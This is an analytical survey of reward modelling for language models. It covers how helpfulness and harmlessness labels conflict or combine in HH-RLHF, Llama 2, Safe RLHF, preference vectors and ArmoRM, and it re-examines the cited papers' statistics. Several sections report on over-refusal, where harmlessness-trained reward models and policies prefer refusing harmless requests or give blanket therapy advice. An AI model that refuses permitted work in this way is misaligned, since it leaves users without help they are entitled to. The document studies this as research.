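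A reversed attribute is worse for tuning than a missing one, because the reward ranks harmful answers higher and tuning makes them more likely. Under the same assumptions as in the GPT-2 example, a correlation of −0.48 would lower harmlessness on such prompts by about 2.1 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 10 nats. Consistent with the direction of this estimate, Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could provoke harmful answers much more easily from policies tuned for helpfulness alone.

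The KL penalty could do little about this. Its weight was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so it subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. Preserving qualities that the labels left out depended on the penalty in the GPT-2 experiments, but here it depended on the second dataset.

### What the harmlessness labels left out

Adding the harmlessness dataset had its own side effect. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help to users who had expressed any displeasure at all.

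Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. To score well on a harmful request, a policy only has to recognise it and reply with something like "I can't answer that." This is much easier to learn than answering a wide range of questions well. During training, the policy's scores on harmlessness prompts reached the upper tail of the scores in the reward model's data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed in the normal range.

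The labelling procedure made this worse. Workers picked the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from there. By the third or fourth turn, the assistant had often already gone along with the harmful request, and the next comparison was between two ways of continuing. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, very few good responses. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, which they call a "hostage negotiator", but a reward model can't learn to prefer such answers if they rarely appear in the comparisons.

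Early versions of the experiment asked workers to pick the less harmful answer, but workers who were trying to provoke harm sometimes got confused about which answer to choose and made mistakes. The researchers still recommended this approach for future work, with clearer instructions. In the meantime, they partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

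I think the choice between asking "which is more harmful?" and "which is less harmful?" deserves more attention than it usually gets. The two questions give the same label for a single pair, but they produce different data across a conversation because each choice determines which answers the next comparison can contain.

### Do any two aims conflict?

The mixing result might only show that reward models transfer badly between datasets. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested transfer more broadly. They trained a separate 1.4-billion-parameter reward model on each of five datasets, then tested each model on all five. The datasets were Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, comparisons of summaries, comparisons of answers based on web searches (WebGPT), and conversations from the volunteer project OpenAssistant.

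Training a model on one source tended to raise its accuracy on that source and lower it on others. On the harmlessness test pairs, training on harmlessness data shifted the score gaps in one direction, while training on any of the other four sources shifted them in another. A preference for good summaries or good search-based answers therefore seems to have more in common with helpfulness than with harmlessness.

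Bai and colleagues also combined their data with comparisons of summaries. Large reward models trained on the combined data did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Some loss from changing datasets is therefore normal, but a strong reversal seems to require two labels that reward opposite behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues' experiments with mixed data support the earlier finding about model size. After mixed training, their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse on all five sources than the best model trained on a single source. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did better on three of them, and it fell short by less than the smaller model on helpfulness and harmlessness.

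Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but tuning also depends on the size of the gap. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured calibration error, the average difference between the probability a reward model implies and how often it is right. For the 7-billion-parameter model, mixing raised this error from 0.008 to 0.018 on helpfulness and from 0.023 to 0.039 on harmlessness. They brought it back to 0.008 and 0.021 by reweighting the five losses in each batch so that their gradients at the final scoring layer cancelled as far as possible. Errors of one to four percentage points are small, so the poorer calibration looks like a secondary drawback of mixing.

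### Two reward models in Llama 2

For the chat version of Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons under separate guidelines. They also trained a separate reward model for each, citing the trade-off that Anthropic had found between the two aims.

Both models were trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. About half of the helpfulness model's training data came from Meta's helpfulness comparisons, and the rest came from its safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model was trained on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The small share of helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, where a rule such as "prefer the refusal" can't identify the better answer.

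Touvron and colleagues tested both models on both kinds of data:

| Test data | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Each model did best on its own subject, but neither scored below 50% on any dataset. This fits the steep ends of Anthropic's mixing curves, where some exposure to the other kind of data seems to prevent the reversal. The helpfulness model came within two points of the safety model on Meta's safety data. The case for two models therefore rests mainly on the helpfulness data, where the safety model trailed by 7 points on Meta's set and nearly 17 on Anthropic's.

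Meta needed a single score to tune the policy. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise, then rescaled the result. This is a hand-written version of the switch that Bai and colleagues think a mixed reward model learns. A developer can inspect the rule and change its threshold without new labels. But the rule uses only one score for each answer, so a safe but very unhelpful answer to a tagged prompt can still get a high reward.

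### Fifty-four small reward models

In 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova used HH-RLHF to study what happens inside reward models when helpfulness and harmlessness are combined. They trained a helpful, a harmless and a mixed reward model from each of three sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a more recent family of small language models. They repeated the training with three random seeds, for a total of 54 models, and tested them on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks.

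The reversal is extreme. The figures below are average accuracies on tasks where the model chooses between two answers, so guessing would give 50%:

| Task | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy: ordinary instructions | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar Natural: which answer follows the instruction | 61.4% | 44.4% | 57.2% |
| LLMBar Adversarial Neighbour: the same, with a tempting wrong answer | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
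| Refusals Dangerous: requests to refuse | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| XSTest: requests to refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest: harmless requests with alarming words | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

On the dangerous requests, the 18 helpful models preferred the refusal in only about 4 of 1,800 judgements.

The third row looks odd because the harmless models did far better than the helpful ones on a test of instruction-following. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. I doubt this, because the harmless models scored only 44% on the natural version of the same test, which has no deceptive answers. A model more sensitive to instructions should do at least as well on that version. A simpler explanation is that harmless models tend to score helpful-looking answers lower, and in the deceptive version the helpful-looking answer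 is the wrong one.

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed reward models often underperform specialists. This is true on individual tasks, but the last two rows of the table suggest that comparing the models one task at a time is unfair. A harmless model gets 99% on the requests it should refuse because it prefers almost any refusal, and it does badly on the harmless requests for the same reason. Averaged over the two XSTest tasks, the helpful models score 51%, the harmless models 52% and the mixed models 75%. The mixed models are clearly the best of the three when a test requires both attributes, even at this size.

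The proportions of the mixture may also explain some of the apparent interference. The study used about 161,000 comparisons, and by Bai and colleagues' counts the full collection has nearly three helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness one. The mixed models resemble the helpful ones on the first three tasks in the table, as one might expect from that ratio. Tanwar and Atanasova didn't vary the proportions, so it isn't possible to tell from their results whether the interference comes from a conflict between the aims or a shortage of harmlessness data.

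### What the retention score measures

To quantify how much the mixed models lose, Tanwar and Atanasova define retention. Let H, S and M be the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models get right. Then

retention = |M ∩ (H ∪ S)| / |H ∪ S|

The metric is the share of items solved by at least one specialist that the mixed model also solves. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, which the paper interprets as limited transfer from the specialists to the mixed model.

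But these specialists often disagree. When they choose different answers from a pair, one of them must be right, so the item goes into H ∪ S even if neither model does better than chance. If two specialists always disagreed, H ∪ S would contain every item, and retention would equal the mixed model's ordinary accuracy.

The adversarial-neighbour task comes close to this. The harmless models get 74% of the pairs right and the helpful models 23%, so together they could cover up to about 90%, given the other figures. The mixed models get 21% right, and retention is 0.24. To retain everything here, a single reward model would have to be right about nearly every pair.

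The same pattern holds across the benchmarks. Average retention is 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, where the mixed models' average accuracy is 61%, and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks, where it is 50%. On 21 of the 25 tasks, retention is within seven points of accuracy. The low retention scores therefore mostly reflect small mixed models doing badly on some tasks, which is already clear from their accuracies.

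Mixing the two datasets lowered scores less in larger SmolLM2 models. On HH-RLHF test data, the mixed model scored about 6 points below the average of its two specialists at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million, and only 1 point below at 1.7 billion. On the dangerous requests, the mixed models' accuracy rose from 15% to 36% to 69% over the same three sizes. GPT-2 showed no steady trend, but its sizes cover a narrower range. All 54 models are tiny compared with Anthropic's 52B reward model from 2022, let alone current systems, so the study is weak evidence of how much large reward models lose from mixing.

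Some tasks were also too hard for these models, so the results don't show whether interference occurred. On one chat benchmark, all three kinds of model scored between 48% and 51%, which means the specialists had no ability for interference to remove.

### Neurons that serve both aims

In the more original part of the study, Tanwar and Atanasova looked for attribute entanglement in the network's representations. They scored each neuron, a single unit in the network's feed-forward layers, by its average activation on the relevant data. They took the top 10% as the neurons associated with an aim, then ablated them (set them to zero) and tested the model again.

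Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpful models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points on average and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5 points. Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmless models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons promotes the corresponding objective and often suppresses the other.

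Ablation may simply have scrambled the scores. The 12-point average change combines six tasks on which the harmless models did well with two on which they should have preferred an answer to a refusal but usually didn't. Accuracy fell from 92% to 66% on the six and rose from 9% to 34% on the two. Both groups moved about 26 points towards the middle, as one would expect from scrambling, which raises accuracy when a model usually prefers the wrong response.

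Two other results fit this reading. After ablation, score gaps shrank towards zero, and the largest SmolLM2 specialists fell from about 74% accuracy on their own test data to between 50% and 52%. Zeroing randomly chosen neurons did less damage, so the ablated neurons clearly matter to the reward model. But a fall to near chance on the aim a model was trained for doesn't show that the same neurons were interfering with the other aim.

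The evidence about shared neurons is stronger. The helpful and harmless models' top neurons overlapped by about 50% (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), while random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons found in only one of the two sets lowered scores by about 1 point at most. With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either unshared group, but that alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

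Shared neurons could indicate either cooperation or conflict, so the researchers copied activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if both specialists' activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The shared neurons averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, while random neurons averaged +0.38. On helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.04, which is too close to zero to suggest much either way.

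So the same neurons can carry opposite signals about harmlessness, depending on the training data. It is less clear that this sharing causes the mixed models' losses. All three reward models start from the same pretrained network, and some neurons may be highly active in that network on almost any text, which would put them on both lists whatever the training data. Comparing the lists with the starting model's most active neurons would help settle this.

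### Rankings of finished reward models

The benchmark *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from larger models. It tests reward models on 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios. Some of its harmlessness pairs require choosing the better of two harmless answers, not just choosing between refusing and complying. Among the top ten models, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness rankings was −0.57. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off and say it is hard for a reward model to do well at both.

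The figure depends heavily on looking only at the top ten. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, averaging each model's two scores for each aim gives a rank correlation between the aims of about +0.67, so better reward models generally score higher on both. Selecting models with a high combined score also tends to create a negative correlation, even if the two abilities are unrelated, because a model that is mediocre on one aim can make the list only by being very good at the other.

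Even among the ten models with the highest overall scores, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the measure. It is about −0.7 when models are scored on picking the best of several answers, but only about −0.2 when that score is averaged with their accuracy on pairs. GPT-4o ranked first of the 19 models on harmlessness and sixth on helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to score the benchmark's answers, which may have favoured the closely related GPT-4o, but Qwen2-72B ranked third on harmlessness and fifth on helpfulness without that advantage.

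## One overall label or two labels on the same pair

The helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF come from different conversations, so the dataset can't be used to isolate the effect of splitting a judgement. A group at Peking University asked workers to judge the same answers on both attributes, and in some cases also to pick the better answer overall. Policies tuned on the two labels performed better than policies tuned on the overall label. They were also trained with extra safety labels and a different objective, so it is less clear that separating the judgements caused the improvement.

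### How workers labelled each pair

The labelling scheme began with *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of answers to provocative questions. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, then built a training method around it. The scheme has three steps:

1. A worker reads one question with one answer and checks them against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime. The answer gets a "safe" label only if the exchange poses no risk in any category, so a responsible answer to a dangerous question is safe.
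2. A worker sees several answers to the same question, with their safety labels, and ranks them by helpfulness. Harm is irrelevant here, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine count as helpful.
3. The worker ranks the same answers again by harmlessness. Every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) expanded the list to 19 categories and added three severity levels. GPT-4 suggested labels, which the workers could accept or change. The workers also gave an overall preference, with the safety labels in view.

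The two later papers print these examples:

| Question | More helpful | Less harmful | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to become a serial killer | B | A | A safe, B unsafe |
| How to hack into a government database | A | B | both unsafe |
| How to bribe an official without leaving evidence | B | B | A unsafe, B safe |

### What the overall label loses

In the serial killer example, answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B is more complete and better structured. Suppose two labellers agree on all of this, but one cares more about safety and picks A overall, while the other cares more about completeness and picks B. Their overall labels contradict each other, even though they would give the same label for each attribute. If labellers split evenly, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss teaches the reward model to give A and B equal scores, although neither labeller thinks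 the answers are equally good.

An overall label loses different information in the hacking example, where both answers recommend deceptive emails carrying malware and A gives more detail. The label has to mark one answer as better, so training on it raises the score of one set of attack instructions. Only the safety labels show that the model shouldn't give either answer.

Under the scheme's rules, a pair can receive 12 combinations of labels, which an overall label reduces to two. If both answers are safe or both are unsafe, either answer can rank higher on each attribute, which gives eight combinations. If only one is safe, the harmlessness ranking is fixed and the helpfulness ranking can vary, which gives four more.

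The bribery example shows that asking separate questions doesn't guarantee separate judgements. The user asks how to offer a bribe. Answer A explains how to pass the money through an intermediary, while answer B says that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The instructions told workers to judge helpfulness independently of safety, yet the worker ranked B higher on helpfulness too. The worker may have thought a lawyer would serve the user better, or disapproval of A may have affected both rankings. In early discussions with the labelling team, Dai and colleagues had found that workers might struggle to understand "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", so they wrote a guide to explain the difference.

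### Did the workers agree more?

Dai and colleagues collected overall labels for the answers from their first round of training and compared them with the separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Agreement between workers was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on overall preference. If guessing gives 50% agreement, these rates are 38%, 33% and 23% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

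The researchers also inspected 10% of the labels. Their average approval rate was at least 90% for separate labels and below 80% for overall ones.

Both results favour separate labels, but there are reasons to discount them:

- **Agreement varies between projects.** In BeaverTails, which used the same scheme, Ji and colleagues found agreement of only 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness. Those figures are 6.6 and 5.6 points below the ones in Safe RLHF, about as large as the gap between separate and overall labels.
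- **The 90% figure was also the pass mark.** The researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they sampled, so accepted batches had to reach that level.
- **The safety labels settle some rankings in advance.** When one answer is safe and the other isn't, workers who follow the rules must give the same harmlessness ranking.

Higher agreement on each attribute also doesn't mean that workers agree on both attributes of a pair. If disagreements on the two attributes are independent, two workers would match on both rankings for only about 46% of pairs (0.69 × 0.6653). The advantage of separate labels is that they show which attribute workers disagree on.

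### A reward model and a cost model

Dai and colleagues trained two networks. The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings using the standard Bradley-Terry loss, with the more helpful answer as the chosen one.

The cost model C gives harmful answers higher scores. Its loss has a similar comparison, plus one term for each answer's safety label:

cost loss = −log σ(C(x, more harmful) − C(x, less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(x, more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(x, less harmful))

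The sign s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms therefore push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. (The PKU-SafeRLHF paper prints only these sign terms, but it later says that a pairwise ranking loss trained the cost model, so the omission is probably a mistake.)

In the serial killer example, if the cost model gives the unsafe answer B a cost of 2 and the safe answer A a cost of −1, the three loss terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs doesn't change the comparison term, because the difference is still 3. But A now has a cost of 4 despite its safe label, and the total loss rises to 4.07.

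Those two sets of scores would be equivalent in an ordinary reward model. The sign terms distinguish them by making zero the border between safe and unsafe. They work like Bradley-Terry comparisons with an imaginary answer on that border, whose cost is zero. In the hacking example, the sign terms push both costs above zero, and the comparison term pushes A's cost above B's.

In the first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe, but correctly ranked only 74.5% of pairs. Classification accuracy fell to about 85% in the next two rounds but stayed well above ranking accuracy.

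### The constraint and its multiplier

A developer could combine the two scores with a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues instead set a limit on cost and maximised helpfulness within it:

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to (average of C(x, y)) + d ≤ 0

They wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They set d to 0 in the first round and 3 in the next two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be −3 or lower. A limit on the average still allows some bad answers. For example, nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 would meet the −3 limit exactly.

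To solve the problem, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the current price of harm. Write J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost plus d. Training looks for

min over the policy, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ · J_C

and alternates between updating the policy and updating λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J_C

In the third round, α was 0.04 and λ started at 1. If the average cost were −1, J_C would be +2, and one update would raise λ to about 1.08. If the average cost were −5, J_C would be −2, and λ would fall to about 0.92. The penalty for harm therefore grows while the policy is over the limit and shrinks once it is well under it.

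A language model could easily satisfy a limit on cost alone by giving useless answers, so the reward model has to favour useful ones. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) ran a classifier over the BeaverTails conversations labelled harmless, and it marked 19% of them as unhelpful. That figure may be rough, because the paper puts the share of safe answers at 55%, whereas BeaverTails itself gives about 45%.

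### Policies trained on one label or two

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. The share of answers to the test prompts that workers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which implies win rates of about 89% and 80% on the usual Elo scale. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

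These results show that the whole method works, but they don't compare one label with two. To make that comparison, the researchers used ordinary RLHF to train another policy on overall labels for the first-round answers. In GPT-4's evaluations, this policy was notably more helpful than Alpaca, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The paper plots these win rates but doesn't give the numbers.

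GPT-4's instructions also mixed the two attributes. The harmlessness prompt required GPT-4 to favour answers that follow the user's instructions, and required an already safe answer "to try to bring more helpful information." An answer could therefore win on harmlessness partly because it was more helpful.

Ji and colleagues give figures for the same kind of comparison in PKU-SafeRLHF. They tuned Alpaca models based on three generations of Llama and measured how often each tuned model beat its starting point, but they don't name the judge.

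| Starting model | Measure | One label | Two labels | Two labels, BeaverTails data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | Helpfulness | 81.4% | 87.3% | 76.8% |
| Alpaca1 | Harmlessness | 86.1% | 86.5% | 83.7% |
| Alpaca2 | Helpfulness | 84.3% | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| Alpaca2 | Harmlessness | 88.6% | 94.0% | 63.8% |
| Alpaca3 | Helpfulness | 82.5% | 87.8% | 74.9% |
| Alpaca3 | Harmlessness | 86.8% | 92.5% | 77.1% |

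On the newer dataset, policies trained on two labels did better than policies trained on one overall label in all six rows, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. Policies trained on BeaverTails (last column) also had two labels, but they did worse in every row than policies trained on the newer dataset's single overall label. The quality of the prompts, answers and judgements seems to have mattered more than the number of labels.

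The two studies also disagree about where the overall label falls short. Dai and colleagues found the main weakness in harmlessness, while the newer study found almost no harmlessness gap for Alpaca1 but a 5.9-point gap in helpfulness. One possible reason is that workers in the newer study could see the safety labels when they chose their overall preference, so some safety information could reach the policy through the overall label.

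### Separation, constraint or extra information?

The two-label policies in both studies differed from the one-label policies in at least three ways. They learned from separate rankings, had a safety label for each answer, and trained under a constraint. Dai and colleagues ran two further experiments that help separate the effects of these differences.

One comparison with Safe RLHF kept the reward and cost models but replaced the constraint with a single score, R − ν · C, where ν was a fixed weight. The researchers tried seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one attribute at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. Since the labels were the same, this suggests that the constraint helped.

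In theory, though, a constraint shouldn't beat every fixed weight. Once λ settles, the best policy under the constraint is also the best policy for a fixed score with ν equal to that λ. The advantage must come from the training process or from details of the comparison. The best fixed weight may have been between the values tested. Safe RLHF also divides its combined score by 1 + λ, which keeps the score from outweighing the KL penalty as λ grows, and the fixed score as printed has no such division.

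The other experiment replaced the cost model with the output of a safety classifier, which removed the harmlessness rankings but kept the safety labels. Harmlessness improved much less. So the rankings seem to add useful information about how harmful an answer is, beyond whether it is safe. The safety labels are also needed because they give the cost scale a meaningful zero, without which the limit can't be set.

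None of this isolates the effect of collecting separate labels. The missing experiment would train a policy on overall labels, then add the same safety labels, cost model and constraint that Safe RLHF uses. If that policy matched Safe RLHF, a separate helpfulness ranking would be unnecessary. A fair test would also use the same amount of labelling effort for both methods.

### Training on each attribute separately

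Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, carried the separation further. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings from PKU-SafeRLHF to train separate policies, then combined the changes in the networks' weights:

1. Starting from one fine-tuned model, they used DPO to train a helpful policy. They then swapped the winners and losers in the same data and trained an unhelpful one.
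2. They subtracted the unhelpful policy's weights from the helpful policy's weights. The difference is the helpfulness vector.
3. They did the same for harmlessness.
4. They added both vectors to the starting model, each multiplied by a coefficient that developers can change later without retraining. The main experiments set both coefficients to 1.

They compared the result with Safe RLHF and with Reward Soup, which tunes one policy on each reward model and averages the policies' weights. They also built a simple single-ranking baseline that used the helpfulness label when both answers were safe and the harmlessness label otherwise. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o gave the scores, and the refusal figures cover harmless factual questions.

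| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| One combined ranking | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% |

Human judges ranked these methods' answers to 100 questions, with another DPO variant replacing the one-ranking baseline. Preference vectors won 77.5% of the helpfulness comparisons and Safe RLHF won 31.8%. Safe RLHF won slightly more of the harmlessness comparisons, 55.0% to 52.2%.

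Reward Soup uses separate labels but no constraint. GPT-4o scored it as more harmless than Safe RLHF on all three models that Liang and colleagues tested, and more helpful on two. A constraint therefore doesn't seem necessary for good results with two labels.

The one-ranking baseline comes closest to testing separation itself. It uses the same rankings as the preference vectors, plus the safety labels, but reduces them to one preference per pair. It scored lower than the vectors on both attributes for all three models, which supports separation. However, some of the vectors' advantage may come from moving the model further. For Llama 3.1 8B, the changes made by the helpful and unhelpful policies had a cosine similarity of −0.71. If the two changes were equally large, subtracting one from the other gives a vector about 1.85 times as long as either, and the method adds two such vectors. Using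 only the changes from the helpful and harmless policies lowered the harmlessness score, measured by the Safe RLHF cost model with its sign reversed, from 3.25 to 1.27.

The training algorithm matters too. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, refusals of harmless questions rose from 10.1% to 69.8%. Yet the reinforcement learning version received a higher helpfulness score from the Safe RLHF reward model, 2.47 versus 2.00 for DPO. They computed that score on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, which are largely dangerous requests, so it might not reflect a sharp drop in helpfulness on ordinary questions.

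Training separately also doesn't stop the attributes from affecting each other once the vectors are combined. Given a prompt about how to design the escape in a game about robbing a convenience store, the model with only the harmlessness vector still suggested a game with hidden pathways. With the helpfulness vector added, the model refused to design the game. Liang and colleagues later added a vector for supportive counselling to a smaller model that already had the other two. Its counselling score rose from −1.92 to 6.49, but its honesty score fell from −1.17 to −1.86, lower than the −1.58 it scored without any vectors.

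## Scoring each answer on several attributes

Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness show which of two answers is better on each attribute, but not by how much. Datasets such as HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback instead score every answer on several attributes. A reward model can learn to predict each score with a separate head, and a developer can then check whether an answer's reward came from its correctness or just its length.

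Scoring an answer on several attributes works only if the scores contain different information. Five ratings may all reflect the rater's overall impression of the answer's quality.

### From ratings to attribute heads

In HelpSteer2, people rate each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last two describe an answer without grading it. A high verbosity rating means the answer is long, which may be good or bad.

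In UltraFeedback, a GPT model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gives an overall score (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*). Machine ratings are easier to collect in bulk than human ratings. UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts, and Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained one model on about 240,000 of its rated answers.

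Developers often turn these ratings back into preference pairs by comparing two answers' overall scores, or the averages of their other four. This discards information, because a pair scored 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair scored 2 and 3. Attribute heads can learn from the ratings directly by minimising the squared error:

loss = Σᵢ (hᵢ(x, y) − ratingᵢ)²

Here hᵢ(x, y) is the score from head i for answer y to prompt x. If people rate an answer 4 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity, and the heads predict 3.5 and 3, the loss is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Adding 10 to both predictions would raise the loss to 211.25, so an attribute head's score, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, is meaningful on its own.

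This meaning is only as clear as the ratings, and people often disagree about them. Wang, He and colleagues analysed HelpSteer2-Disagreements, a dataset with several people's ratings of the same answer:

| Share of answers with | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings at least two points apart | 43.5% | 42.0% |
| Ratings in separate clusters | 28.2% | 27.8% |
| Both low and high ratings | 24.3% | 24.2% |

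These figures would overstate disagreement in ordinary data if the dataset has an unusually high share of contested answers. But disagreement is still a problem for attribute heads, because a head minimizes squared error by predicting the average rating. An answer that half the raters score 0 and half score 4 therefore gets the same target as an answer that everyone scores 2.

Wang, He and colleagues tried to preserve this difference. Their diffusion reward model turns random noise into a set of attribute scores in several steps, so repeated runs on the same answer give different scores. These scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of answers that had both low and high helpfulness ratings. They also did so for 37.6% of answers whose ratings were within a point of each other, so the clusters are at best a rough guide to disagreement.

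### How many attributes are there?

The helpfulness and correctness rows of that table are almost the same. This may be because raters tend to call an answer helpful when they think it is correct, but the two judgements could also be separate and happen to be equally hard.

Correlations between ratings give a more direct answer. One common way to count independent attributes looks at how evenly the variance spreads over uncorrelated components. If K attributes all have the same correlation ρ with each other, the effective number is

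K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ²)

and the largest component has a share (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K of the variance. For five attributes, as in HelpSteer2, this gives:

| Correlation between attributes | Effective number | Share of the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 92% |

Five ratings that correlate with each other at 0.6 contain about as much variety as two independent ones. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report that most of the attributes they used were highly correlated with verbosity, which is enough to make those attributes correlate with each other. For example, two attributes that each correlate at 0.7 with verbosity, and have nothing else in common, correlate with each other at 0.49.

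One experiment seems to support using more attributes. Wang, He and colleagues trained one diffusion model on 240,000 answers rated on UltraFeedback's five attributes, and another on 284,000 rated answers from several datasets that together cover 19 attributes. On the benchmark RewardBench v2, the first scored 54.6 and the second 63.9. The researchers credit the richer set of attributes. But the second model was also trained on prompts and answers from more sources, which could have helped even if the additional attributes were redundant.

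### ArmoRM: nineteen heads and a gate

The 19 attributes come from ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues released in 2024. They built it in four steps:

1. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that others had already trained on pairwise preferences, and froze it.
2. They fitted one linear head for each of 19 attributes from eight datasets. With the network frozen, this was ordinary linear regression and ran on a CPU.
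3. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score.
4. They trained a small gating network that reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. This step used the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of preference pairs.

Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and answer B scores 0.3 and 0.8. On a dangerous prompt, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8, so A gets 0.34 and B gets 0.70. On a maths prompt, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give A 0.83 and B 0.35. Llama 2 had a hand-written rule for switching between its two reward models, and ArmoRM learns a smoother version of that rule. But the gate's weights depend only on the prompt. If a harmless question gets a harmful answer, the safety head may give it a low score, but that score will have little effect on the total.

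The gate can't correct for verbosity by itself, because it can't give any head a negative weight. That is why the third step is needed. For each head, Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose λᵢ so that the corrected score

rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. They used rank correlation. With ordinary correlation and scores measured in standard deviations, λᵢ would simply be the correlation between the two scores. A head that correlated at 0.6 with verbosity would then take 1.2 points off an answer that was two standard deviations wordier than average.

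This correction treats the whole association with length as a bias. If longer answers to hard questions are more complete, the helpfulness head loses that information too. The correction also makes the correlation zero only on UltraFeedback's answers, and a policy trained against the reward may write answers in which length relates differently to the other attributes.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from hard chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). The result was strong for 2024, but it is unclear how much the attributes contributed, because the gate also learned from ten sets of preference pairs. A fair control would have used those pairs to train a small network on the frozen model without attribute heads.

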